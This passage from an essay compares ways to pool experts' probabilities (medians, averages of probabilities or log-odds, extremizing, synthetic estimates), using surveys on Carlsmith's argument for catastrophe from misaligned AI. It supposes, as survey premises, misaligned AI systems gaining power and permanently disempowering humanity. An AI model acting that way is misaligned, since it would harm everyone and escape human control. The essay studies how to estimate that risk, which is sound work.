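Yet the median of their overall answers was 1%, five times as high. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, even with only three reviewers and two premises, because the product of medians generally doesn't equal the median of products.

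| | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Reviewer B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Reviewer C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

The median probabilities for the two premises multiply to 25%, but the median probability for the conclusion is 9%. Reviewer C gave the middle answer on both premises, so C's answers are the medians, even though C's conclusion is the outlier. Someone in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another, or on the conclusion that follows from both.

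As with averages, the error can go in either direction. If the reviewers had answered (90%, 40%), (40%, 90%) and (40%, 40%), the median premises would multiply to 16%, while the median conclusion would be 36%. The superforecasters' results include errors in both directions. In September 2022 the product of their median premises was 0.9%, three times their median overall answer. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2%, which would suggest that the group had become much less worried, but the median overall answer had risen to 1%.

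Part of the gap may also arise because some forecasters don't get their overall answer by multiplying their premise probabilities. In September 2022, one of the AI experts gave premise probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but an overall answer of 15%. For another, the figures were 0.007% and 5%. Good Judgment had asked the forecasters whether their direct estimate differed from their product, because people may handle a long chain of conditions badly and get too low a figure. The published individual answers come from the first round, so they can't be used to work out how much each cause contributed to the final gap.

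The same problem turned up when Epstein combined the rulings of the four AI judges. Each judge set a difficulty for a player's action and a modifier to add to the roll of a 20-sided die, and the action succeeded if the total reached the difficulty. On one action the judges chose:

- difficulty 14 with a modifier of +3, a 50% chance of success
- difficulty 11 with +3, a 65% chance
- difficulty 17 with +9, also a 65% chance
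- difficulty 12 with +6, a 75% chance

The second and third judges give the action exactly the same chance of success, even though the judges' difficulties look far apart. Epstein first took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, which here gives 13 and +4.5, a pair no judge had chosen. Across the whole experiment, this method and the median of the judges' implied odds gave different results on 307 of 378 rulings, by about two points of difficulty on average and by as many as seven. Epstein then switched to calculating each judge's probability and taking the median of those.

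### One number per person

Defenders of the median make the same reply for AI risk. They say that each expert should reach a conclusion first, and that the organisers should then take the median of those conclusions. They still use the premise medians to find out where the experts disagree, but they object to multiplying them. They therefore take the superforecasters' answer to be 1%, because the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the premise medians is nobody's opinion.

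That avoids the multiplication problem, but the organisers still have to decide which number to treat as each person's conclusion. In September 2022 the median of the forecasters' overall answers was 0.3%. Multiplying each forecaster's own six probabilities and taking the median of those products gives 0.14%. The overall answer seems the better choice, because a forecaster who distrusts the product of her six probabilities can give a different figure as her overall answer.

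A more basic objection is that a median can hide disagreement about the reasons for a conclusion. Reviewers A and B both arrive at 9%, but each doubts a premise that the other thinks is very likely. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, note that such agreement may be spurious. They develop the alternative, in which a group first agrees on probabilities for the basic claims and then derives the rest from them, as a single rational person would.

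Dietrich and List's results give a defender of the median little reason to take that route, though. They prove that the group's probabilities must be weighted averages of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every claim, if the basic claims are logically connected in certain ways, the group's probability for each claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim, and the group keeps any certainty that all its members share. Medians can fail to give coherent probabilities in such cases. If three experts divide 100% among three possible futures as (80%, 10%, 10%), (10%, 80%, 10%) and (10%, 10%, 80%), the median for each future is 10%, so the three medians add up to only 30%.

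Carlsmith's premises avoid this problem because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so any six numbers between 0% and 100% are consistent with each other. We can therefore multiply the experts' median probabilities for each premise without contradiction, but the product may still be far from the typical expert's overall probability.

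## The case for averaging the probabilities

Unlike the median, the average of the probabilities depends on how far the other answers are from the middle. For Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, the average is at least 16.8%, about six times the median of 2.75%. (This counts Soares's answer of ">77%" as 77%. If he meant 100%, the average would be 18.7%.) Kokotajlo and Soares account for about 12 of the 16.8 percentage points. Defenders of the average think the two should have this much influence, because even a modest chance that the most worried reviewers are right is a large risk.

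### If one expert is right

Suppose exactly one of n experts has the right probability for an event X, and you can't tell which. Let wᵢ be your probability that expert i is the right one, so that the weights add up to 1, and let pᵢ be that expert's answer. If expert i is right, your probability for X should be pᵢ. The law of total probability says that you can split a probability into cases, multiply the chance of each case by the probability of X in that case, and add up the results:

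P(X) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is the linear pool, with equal weights if you have no reason to favour anyone.

It isn't obvious what being "right" means for an event that happens at most once. Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, describes an expert whose probabilities are well calibrated and use all the available information, so that the other experts have nothing to add. You must also be unable to tell which expert she is, even after hearing everyone's answers. Few real panels fit that description. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, use the same formula but interpret the weights more loosely, as your view of how well each expert's starting beliefs, compared with the others', represent appropriate beliefs.

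The weights should change as evidence comes in. Evans and Guo's rule is to multiply each expert's weight by the probability she gave to what then happened, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, and one gave a 5% chance to a serious AI accident before 2030 while the other gave it 20%. If the accident happens, their weights become 20% and 80%. (Averaging log-odds needs no such change, a property known as external Bayesianity.)

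### Why the averaged premises don't multiply

The same reasoning explains why averaging premises and averaging conclusions give different results. In the earlier example, Ann gave each of two premises 90% and Bob gave each 10%, so their conclusions were 81% and 1%. Averaging the conclusions gave 41%, while averaging each premise first gave 25%. If one of them is right and you can't tell which, the answer is 41%.

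The premise-by-premise calculation goes wrong at the second premise because it keeps the weights equal. If the first premise is true, that is evidence for Ann, who expected it, so her weight rises from 50% to 90%. The average for the second premise is then 82%, and multiplying it by the 50% for the first premise gives 41% again.

Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, while averaging the probabilities for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, half as much. The second figure is lower because reviewers who gave high probabilities to some premises tended to give high probabilities to others. If all six premises came true, Kokotajlo's weight in the average would rise from 11% to 43%, and Thorstad's would fall to almost nothing.

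Evans and Guo note that even if every expert considers two events independent, the events are generally dependent under the averaged probabilities. This seems right for someone who doesn't know whom to believe, since whether each event happens is evidence about which expert to trust. Critics of the linear pool sometimes count this dependence as a fault.

### Bets and expected value

Suppose you win a game only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the average is 25%. Someone offers you a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. Your expected gain is

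0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

so you should take it. The average of log-odds is only 9%, which would turn the same bet into an expected loss of $11. To see which is correct, imagine 200 people playing the game, half of them with each kind of coin. About 50 win and collect $4,000 between them, and the other 150 lose $3,000. That is a gain of $5 per person.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which the two rules differ much more. The choice is between a sure 10 units of value and a gamble that pays 500 units with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The average probability is about 5%, so the gamble is worth about 25 units and is the better choice. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5 units, less than the sure 10.

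Suppose the second expert now lowers her probability to 0.0000001%. The average of the two probabilities hardly changes, but the average of their log-odds falls so far that you would still refuse the gamble if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord thinks you should take the gamble with the larger prize however low the second expert's probability is, as long as you can't rule out that the first expert is right.

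His most vivid case involves two surveyors who inspect a house where you plan to stay. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other gives it one chance in ten trillion. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, which is a good reason to sleep somewhere else, whereas averaging the log-odds gives about one in three million, which makes the house seem safe.

Rental houses almost never have a 50% chance of collapsing overnight, so the first surveyor has probably made a mistake, and her estimate should get less weight. But even if you give her only a 1% chance of being right, the chance of a collapse tonight is still about one in 200, and most people would look for another house.

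The 25% doesn't carry over to later nights, though. Each night the house survives is evidence that the second surveyor is right, so if it survives ten, there is little reason to worry. Ord makes the same point about an institution that one expert gives a 10% chance of failing each year and another a 0.1% chance. Averaging the two rates gives 5.05% and an expected life of about 20 years. But the institution lasts ten years on average if the first expert is right and a thousand if the second is, so its expected life is 505 years. It is therefore safer to work out what each expert's view implies for the decision and average the results. For a single event with a fixed loss, such as a catastrophe by 2070, this is the same as averaging the probabilities.

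These examples show convincingly how to act when you are unsure which of two probabilities is right, but an expert panel may not resemble that uncertainty. In the coin game, the chance is either 1% or 49% by stipulation, whereas two experts who give those answers may both be making noisy estimates of a probability in between. A defender of averaging log-odds can therefore accept Ord's bets and still deny that one of the experts must be right.

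### Probabilities that add up

Averages of probabilities also stay consistent when someone splits a question into parts. Suppose two experts consider two kinds of AI catastrophe, one from misuse and one from loss of control, and assume for simplicity that at most one can happen.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Average of probabilities | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11% |
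| Average of log-odds | 3.2% | 3.2% | 11% |

If you average the experts' probabilities, the results for the two kinds of catastrophe add up to the total risk. If you average their log-odds, the total risk is 11% when the organisers ask one question about it, but about 6.5% when they ask about each kind separately and add the results. Averaging log-odds lacks a property that statisticians call marginalization. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines this as getting the same probability for an event whether you pool the experts' probabilities for its parts and then add them up, or add up each expert's probabilities first and then pool the totals.

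Mennen's main argument against averaging log-odds uses a similar case. Exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome one third. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the three add up to about 97% instead of 100%. Mennen concludes that averaging log-odds can't be the correct rule under any conditions.

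Jaime Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* replies that the mistake is merging outcomes too early. Expert 1's odds across A, B and C are 2:1:1, and the others' are 1:2:1 and 1:1:2. If you take the geometric mean for each outcome and rescale, all three get one third. You get a different answer for A only if you first merge B and C into "not A". In Sevilla's view, an expert's evidence about A against "not A" depends on how likely you thought B and C were to begin with, so no single number can summarise it.

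This makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but Mennen answers that the probability of A now depends on which other questions the organisers ask. It is 32.5% if they ask only about A and 33.3% if they also ask about B and C. Whatever the experts say, splitting "not A" into separate outcomes never lowers the probability of A and may raise it. If you know this in advance, you should have started with a higher probability.

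The repair can also lower the total risk of the two kinds of catastrophe, even when the experts agree on that total. If you include "neither" as a third outcome, to which both experts give 89%, the rescaled probabilities put the chance of a catastrophe at 6.6%, not 11%. A defender of log-odds could fairly say that the agreement is spurious, since each expert worries about a catastrophe that the other thinks unlikely. But a government that asked both experts for the total risk and heard 11% twice would struggle to make sense of a pooled figure of 6.6%.

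According to Evans and Guo, the linear pool is effectively the only rule that satisfies marginalization. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem close to Dietrich and List's, which says that a rule must be linear if it respects consensus and pools each claim separately. The theorem does not apply to claims that form a single chain, each implying the next. Carlsmith's argument is such a chain if you ask only how far events get, since reaching the fifth step implies having passed the first four. The theorem therefore supports averaging only if the panel also answers other questions, such as how the total risk divides between misuse and loss of control.

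Some statisticians don't think marginalization is worth having. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two political science professors, and also asks each for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes that possibility seriously, he should stop trusting that professor about New Jersey too. A rule with fixed weights, applied only to the answers about where Nixon lives, would ignore this information. The example seems to be a good argument for setting the weights after reading all the answers, but a much weaker one against averaging.

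Another criticism is that a pooled probability is nobody's belief, so it needn't behave like one person's. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this criticism to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek. It may be enough for a report that only describes a panel, but a funder who adopts the pooled number as her own probability and spends money based on it needs her probabilities to add up.

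### When the highest answers dominate

In the made-up panel of five, most of the 21.2% average came from the one expert who said 80%. Real panels show the same pattern. In September 2022, five superforecasters put the probability of Carlsmith's conclusion between 5% and 15%. Their answers raise the average of the 18 single-number answers to between 2% and 4%, although the median is about 0.3%.

The derivation implies that if the most worried of five experts puts the risk at 80% and has a one-in-five chance of being right, the risk is at least 16%, whatever the other four say. Someone who finds the average of 21% too high has to argue that she deserves less weight. Giving her 5% and dividing the rest equally among the others lowers the average to about 10%.

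Commenters on Mennen's essay use a lottery example to show how much the average depends on that choice of weights. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The equally weighted average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. But the tenth person is wrong, and anyone who knows how lotteries work would give her estimate no weight.

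But suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and again say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The ten answers are the same as before, but now you should listen to the outlier.

It is hard to say which case AI risk is closer to. All of Carlsmith's reviewers had read his report, so Kokotajlo and Soares probably don't know a decisive fact that the others could have looked up. They also haven't made an obvious blunder like the lottery player's. So equal weights are a reasonable starting point, but they are a judgement about the reviewers, and the average of 17% depends on that judgement.

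### One in a thousand or one in a million

If one expert says 10%, the average is almost the same whether the other says one in 1,000 (5.05%) or one in a million (5.00%). Critics object that a careful expert wouldn't say one in a million without strong evidence, and that the average ignores this evidence. Averaging log-odds would give about 1% and 0.03%.

Mennen replies that a tiny probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the exact sequence of the next 20 coin flips. The first knows nothing special and gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance, and so claims to know something remarkable, even though this is the higher probability.

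He adds that decisions depend on differences in probability. If an event is important enough to make small probabilities matter, the chance that the higher estimate is right matters more than exactly how small the lower one is. Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's conclusion was 0.00002%. If he had said 1%, the average of the twelve reviewers would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly change anyone's budget.

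Averaging works as long as someone on the panel gives a high answer that deserves some weight. If every expert puts the risk below one in 1,000, the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million decides whether the problem deserves any money, but the highest answer still largely determines the average. Thorstad reached his figure by giving specific premises very low probabilities, not by using a default like the one for coin sequences, so his reasons are worth considering even though his figure barely affects the average.

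### Experts who know different things

Like the median, the average loses information when experts have separate evidence, so it tends to be underconfident. Ord gives an extreme example in which players A, B and C are each dealt one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King. The highest card wins, and you want to know C's chance. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell you 50%. Either would have said 0% if they held the King, so neither has it. C must have the King and is certain to win, but the average is still 50%. Ord concludes that no formula that uses only a list of probabilities can be right in general. The derivation of the linear pool doesn't apply here because A and B are both right about what they know, and each knows something the other doesn't.

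Mennen accepts this limit. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence brings each down to 25%, the combined probability should be 10%. If they start at 10% and independent evidence brings each up to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. Averaging gives 25% in both cases.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, are more critical of the linear pool. They argue that it is justifiable as a procedure but not on epistemic grounds, meaning as a way to reach well-founded beliefs. They prefer other rules, chosen according to whether the experts rely on shared or private information. The derivation from total probability does justify the linear pool epistemically, but only for someone willing to treat the experts as rival candidates for the right answer.

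Correcting the average for separate evidence would be difficult with AI risk, because the correction depends on the probability each expert started from. If two experts both say 5%, their combined estimate should be about 1% if independent evidence brought them down from 20%, and about 21% if it brought them up from 1%. Freitas Groff's reference classes gave starting points from 5% to 60% for a related question. Carlsmith's reviewers also share much of their evidence, so a correction that treated it as independent would count the same arguments up to twelve times.

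## The case for averaging the log-odds

Jaime Sevilla recommends averaging log-odds by default, and objects that averaging probabilities discards what the most confident experts know. In his example, an outsider who knows little about a question answers 10%, and an insider with privileged information answers either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Averaging the probabilities gives about 5% in both cases, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

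### The scale on which evidence adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a multiplication when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

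A given piece of evidence moves the log-odds by the same amount wherever an expert starts. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one tenth, which is strong enough to move someone from 50% to 9%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, accordingly interpret the average of log-odds as the average of the experts' evidence.

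Mennen thinks the insider example is unfair because we know that one expert knows more than the other, so we should give her more weight under any rule. Sevilla answers that the example works just as well if both experts are equally knowledgeable and well calibrated.

In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden consider one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. Averaging the log-odds gives about 3%, while averaging the probabilities gives about 25%. They prefer the lower figure if the experts are calibrated, because a calibrated expert says 0.1% only on strong evidence but may say 50% with no evidence at all.

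Their other example has three possible outcomes. One expert nearly rules out the first, the other nearly rules out the second, and each splits the remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes. Averaging on the log scale gives the third outcome about 95%, while averaging the probabilities gives it 50%.

Ord's card game has the same structure. Suppose you ask players A and B about all three players' chances instead of only C's. A gives A, B and C chances of 0%, 50% and 50%, and B gives them 50%, 0% and 50%. If you take the geometric mean for each player and rescale, C's chance is 100%, which is correct. Averaging the probabilities still gives C a 50% chance. But the correct result depends on asking about all three players, and Mennen objected that such choices shouldn't affect the answer.

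Averaging log-odds can also do better when nobody has separate evidence but some experts are more up to date. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated an event whose probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each expert sees the news up to a random moment and reports the probability then. Experts who looked later tend to give more extreme answers, which deserve the extra weight that averaging log-odds gives them. This method beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. But an extreme answer suggests more knowledge here only because everyone starts from 50%. If the starting point were 1%, an expert who said 20% would have seen more news than one who still said 1%, even though 20% is less extreme.

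### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose an organiser pools a panel's answers, and then a serious AI accident happens. Everyone agrees that such an accident is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The organiser can multiply the pooled odds by four, or she can let each expert update and then pool the new answers. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both methods always give the same result.

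Let the experts have odds o₁, …, oₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, and let K be the likelihood ratio they agree on. For the average of log-odds, the two routes are:

update, then pool: (K·o₁)^w₁ × … × (K·oₙ)^wₙ = K^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × (o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ)

pool, then update: K × (o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ)

These are equal because the weights add up to 1. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, no other pooling formula has this property.

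If two equally weighted experts say 1% and 20%, averaging their log-odds gives 4.8%. After the accident, which quadruples the odds, the result is 16.7% whether the update comes before or after the averaging. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 10.5%, which updates to 32%. But if the experts update first, they say 3.9% and 50%, which average to 27%.

Mennen regards external Bayesianity as a fault in any rule that gives the experts equal weights. The expert who said 20% was less surprised by the accident than the other expert, so she should now get more weight. Under the reweighting rule from the previous section, her weight rises from 50% to 61%, and the weighted average of the updated probabilities is 32%, the same as updating the pooled figure gave. The average of probabilities therefore handles new evidence correctly as long as the weights are updated too. Applying the new weights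 to the average of log-odds gives 22% instead of 16.7%, so external Bayesianity is lost.

Sevilla accepts that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but he doubts that pooling their answers provides any such evidence. Mennen seems to be right when the experts hold rival theories, because an accident that one theory made more likely is evidence for that theory. If the experts differ only through small errors in reading the same facts, one accident is little evidence of whom to trust, and keeping the weights fixed does little harm. Sevilla considers external Bayesianity less important than the rule's accuracy on resolved questions.

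### Scoring rules and pooling rules

Neyman and Roughgarden also derive the average of log-odds with an argument that doesn't involve updating. They start from proper scoring rules, which score forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score if she reports her real probability. If she gave probability x to the outcome that happened, her penalty is (1 − x)² under the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, and −ln x under the logarithmic rule.

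Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and you must submit your own forecast. You know nothing about the subject, so you could pick an expert at random and copy her answer. Neyman uses these numbers to show that you can do better than that, whatever the outcome.

| Scoring rule | Your forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | A random expert's (expected penalty) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
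| Quadratic | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic | A random expert's (expected penalty) | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic | 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 |

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 30%, the average of the experts' probabilities, saves you 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. A forecast of 35% would save more if the event happened but less than 0.01 if it didn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the best guaranteed saving is about 0.11, and you get it by forecasting 25%, the probability that comes from averaging the experts' log-odds.

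To see why, look at how much better a forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a forecast of p, the difference is

quadratic: p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

logarithmic: ln p − ln(1 − p) = the log-odds of p

Your saving is the same in both cases only if this difference for your forecast equals the average of the experts' differences. Averaging 2p − 1 is the same as averaging the probabilities, and averaging ln p − ln(1 − p) is averaging the log-odds. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that every continuous proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions has its own pooling rule, derived in this way.

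The choice between the two rules then depends on how much differences between small probabilities matter to you. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it 1% gets a quadratic penalty of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 1.00. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. Neyman advises that anyone who would round both forecasts to zero may as well average probabilities.

That is a useful way to find out what you care about, but it doesn't show that 25% is closer to the truth than 30%. The theorem only compares your forecast with copying a random expert, and it doesn't depend on the experts' reasons. If you accept Mennen's point that decisions depend on differences in probability, the theorem also supports averaging probabilities, because the quadratic rule scores forecasts by those differences.

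### Extremizing

Averaging the experts' evidence makes sense if they all saw the same evidence and made different errors in reading it. If each expert also has private evidence, that evidence should be added together.

Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, so together they have 100 heads in 200 tosses. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias with a geometric mean, they end up only as confident as someone who has seen 50 heads in 100. The pooled estimate is centered in the right place, but it gives the evidence half the weight it should. An ordinary average does worse, because it peaks near both 30% and 70% heads, although the combined tosses suggest a fair coin.

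Averaging gives the experts' private evidence too little weight, and extremizing compensates by moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. Let S be the log-odds that the shared evidence supports, including any starting point the experts share, and let eᵢ be what expert i's private evidence adds. Assume the private pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given whether the event happens.

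- Expert i's answer is Lᵢ = S + eᵢ.
- The average of the answers is L̄ = S + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.
- All the evidence together supports S + (e₁ + … + eₙ), which equals S + n(L̄ − S).

The average counts the shared evidence in full but only one nth of the private evidence. Multiplying the average's distance from S by n corrects this. In an earlier example, three experts started at 1% and each found independent evidence that justified 5%. The formula gives the correct 59%.

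Real experts' private evidence usually overlaps, so a smaller factor d takes the place of n:

extremized log-odds = S + d(L̄ − S)

If the forecasters have no private evidence, d is 1 and the average doesn't change. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar build a statistical model of the overlap in forecasters' evidence, because they think differences in what forecasters know often matter more than random error.

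Baron, Mellers and colleagues add a reason based on random error in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). An expert whose best estimate is 98% can err a long way down but only two points up, so errors pull an average of probabilities towards 50%. They note that this doesn't affect the median and arguably doesn't affect the average of log-odds either. The case for extremizing log-odds therefore rests mainly on each expert having evidence that the others lack.

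In practice, forecasters often set S to zero, so the formula multiplies the average log-odds by d and pushes the result away from 50%. Sevilla first suggested a factor of 2.5. He later moved to about 1.73 for large panels, based on a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden that assumes each further forecast adds less than the one before. Ord's card game breaks that assumption, since A's and B's answers are much more informative together than separately. Neyman cautioned that the theory was about estimating quantities, not log-odds, and that the factor should ultimately come from data.

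Using 50% as the starting point can be badly wrong for rare events. Satopää and Ungar (2015) extremize away from the marginal mean, which is roughly the probability before anyone adds private evidence. For the three experts who rose from 1% to 5%, pushing away from 1% by a factor of three gives 59%. Pushing away from 50% gives 0.015%, which is lower than the 1% they started from even though their evidence raised their estimates. For the made-up panel of five, whose average in log-odds is 5.3%, Sevilla's factor of 1.73 gives 16% when pushing away from 1% and 0.7% when pushing away from 50%. No one knows which starting point is right for AI catastrophe, so extremizing can make the estimate either much higher or much lower.

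The correction also works badly when the experts have already pooled their evidence, as the superforecasters did when they discussed Carlsmith's argument. Neyman suspects that the factor should grow with the spread of the answers, because experts who agree closely probably know the same things. Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that this rule would require a very large correction. But Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely after reading the same report, so a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that the experts have much separate evidence.

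A factor that worked on old questions may also be wrong for new ones. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would have been too strong for the later ones. If a panel is overconfident, its combined forecast would need to move towards the starting point instead of away from it.

Extremizing also means the pool is no longer externally Bayesian. The exponents in the formula add up to d instead of 1, so if all the experts update on the same accident before the organiser pools and extremizes their probabilities, the accident counts d times.

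### One answer near zero

An average of log-odds is sensitive to small probabilities, even mistaken ones. If the lowest answer in the panel of five changes from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the pooled probability falls from 5.3% to 1.4%. An answer of 0% would make it zero.

The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers show the same sensitivity. With "<0.001%" counted as 0.001% and ">77%" as 77%, averaging their log-odds gives 1.3%, about half the median. Without the two lowest answers, it would give 7.4%. If the anonymous reviewer who wrote "<0.001%" meant one in a billion, the pooled risk would roughly halve to 0.6%, even though nobody on the panel would consider one in 100,000 and one in a billion practically different answers to this question.

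The usual fixes are to drop equal numbers of the highest and lowest answers, or to set a minimum and raise any answer below it to that minimum.

| Treatment of the twelve answers | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Drop the lowest and the highest | 2.2% |
| Drop the two lowest and the two highest | 3.3% |
| Raise answers below 0.01% to 0.01% | 2.6% |
| Raise answers below 0.1% to 0.1% | 3.7% |

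All of these are defensible, and the highest result is nearly three times the lowest. The organisers' choice of floor can only raise the estimate, and a matching ceiling of 99.9% would not offset this because no reviewer gave an answer above it.

Both repairs are also hard to reconcile with the reason for using log-odds. Sevilla wanted an answer of 1 in 10,000 to count differently from 1 in 1,000, and a floor of 0.1% makes them identical. If very low answers reflect strong evidence, the organisers shouldn't trim them, and if the answers don't, the insider example gives no reason to prefer log-odds. Sevilla advises excluding poorly calibrated outliers where possible, and otherwise using a rule less sensitive to them, such as the median.

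Telling a poorly calibrated outlier from a well-informed one requires a track record. Neyman and Roughgarden studied how to learn experts' weights from past results. If one expert puts almost no probability on something that then happens, a logarithmic pool that includes her can have a loss too large to make up later. Neyman and Roughgarden could therefore guarantee good results only by assuming that the experts are calibrated, or at least that no expert understates a probability by more than a fixed factor. Nobody can check that assumption for Carlsmith's reviewers, whose answers differ by a factor of several million.

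Sevilla makes an important exception for numbers that come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, where he recommends averaging the probabilities. His example is someone who estimates when transformative AI will arrive, first assuming that it will grow out of today's transformer models (the design behind current language models) and then assuming that it will come from emulated brains. By the law of total probability, the two estimates should be averaged, each weighted by the probability of its assumption. He would reserve log-odds for experts who have already weighed the competing assumptions and each other's arguments.

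Sevilla made this distinction partly in response to Ord's examples, which he said had made him less confident in his original advice. It doesn't settle how to combine the estimates of a panel like Carlsmith's. Thorstad gave the premise on alignment difficulty 0.1%, and Soares gave it 95%. If those figures come from incompatible views of how AI systems will behave, Sevilla's exception favours averaging the probabilities. If each man had already allowed for the chance that the other is right, Sevilla's default of averaging the log-odds applies, though it is hard to see how anyone who had done so could still answer 0.1%.

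## The case for keeping the whole distribution

Averaging the probabilities from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gives a risk of about 17%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.3%. The health economist Alex Bates, who writes online as Froolow, thinks the choice between such figures matters less than how the estimates are spread. In his 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, he reports a single number, 1.6%, but warns readers not to put much weight on it. His main claim is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%, with a small chance that the risk is above 50%.

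Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the FTX Future Fund. The fund put the risk at 15% if AGI is built and said that a figure as low as 3% would change its direction. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy held its own contest. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists the essay as the winner of a $25,000 third prize and adds that the judges do not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

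### Synthetic estimates

Bates's method produces what he calls synthetic estimates. For each of the six premises, you pick a respondent at random and take that person's probability, so the probabilities usually come from different people. You then multiply the six probabilities together, and repeat this thousands of times to see how the products are spread. If 42 people each answer six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations.

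Sandberg, Drexler and Ord developed this method in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) to study why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilisations. People usually estimate the number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most use a single best guess for each factor.

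A simplified example shows what goes wrong when single estimates replace whole distributions. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the probability of intelligent life at each star, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has none 21% of the time.

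Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor of the real Drake equation from the values in the published literature. The resulting estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but about 30% were below one. Anyone who takes that literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised by an empty galaxy.

### The survey and its results

Bates recruited respondents through three online communities whose members often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as full or marginal experts. His questions followed Carlsmith's argument with two changes. He asked people to assume that AGI is invented, which removed the timelines premise and the 2070 deadline. He also added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, because the Future Fund wanted to separate misuse from loss of control.

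| Premise, given the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
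| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
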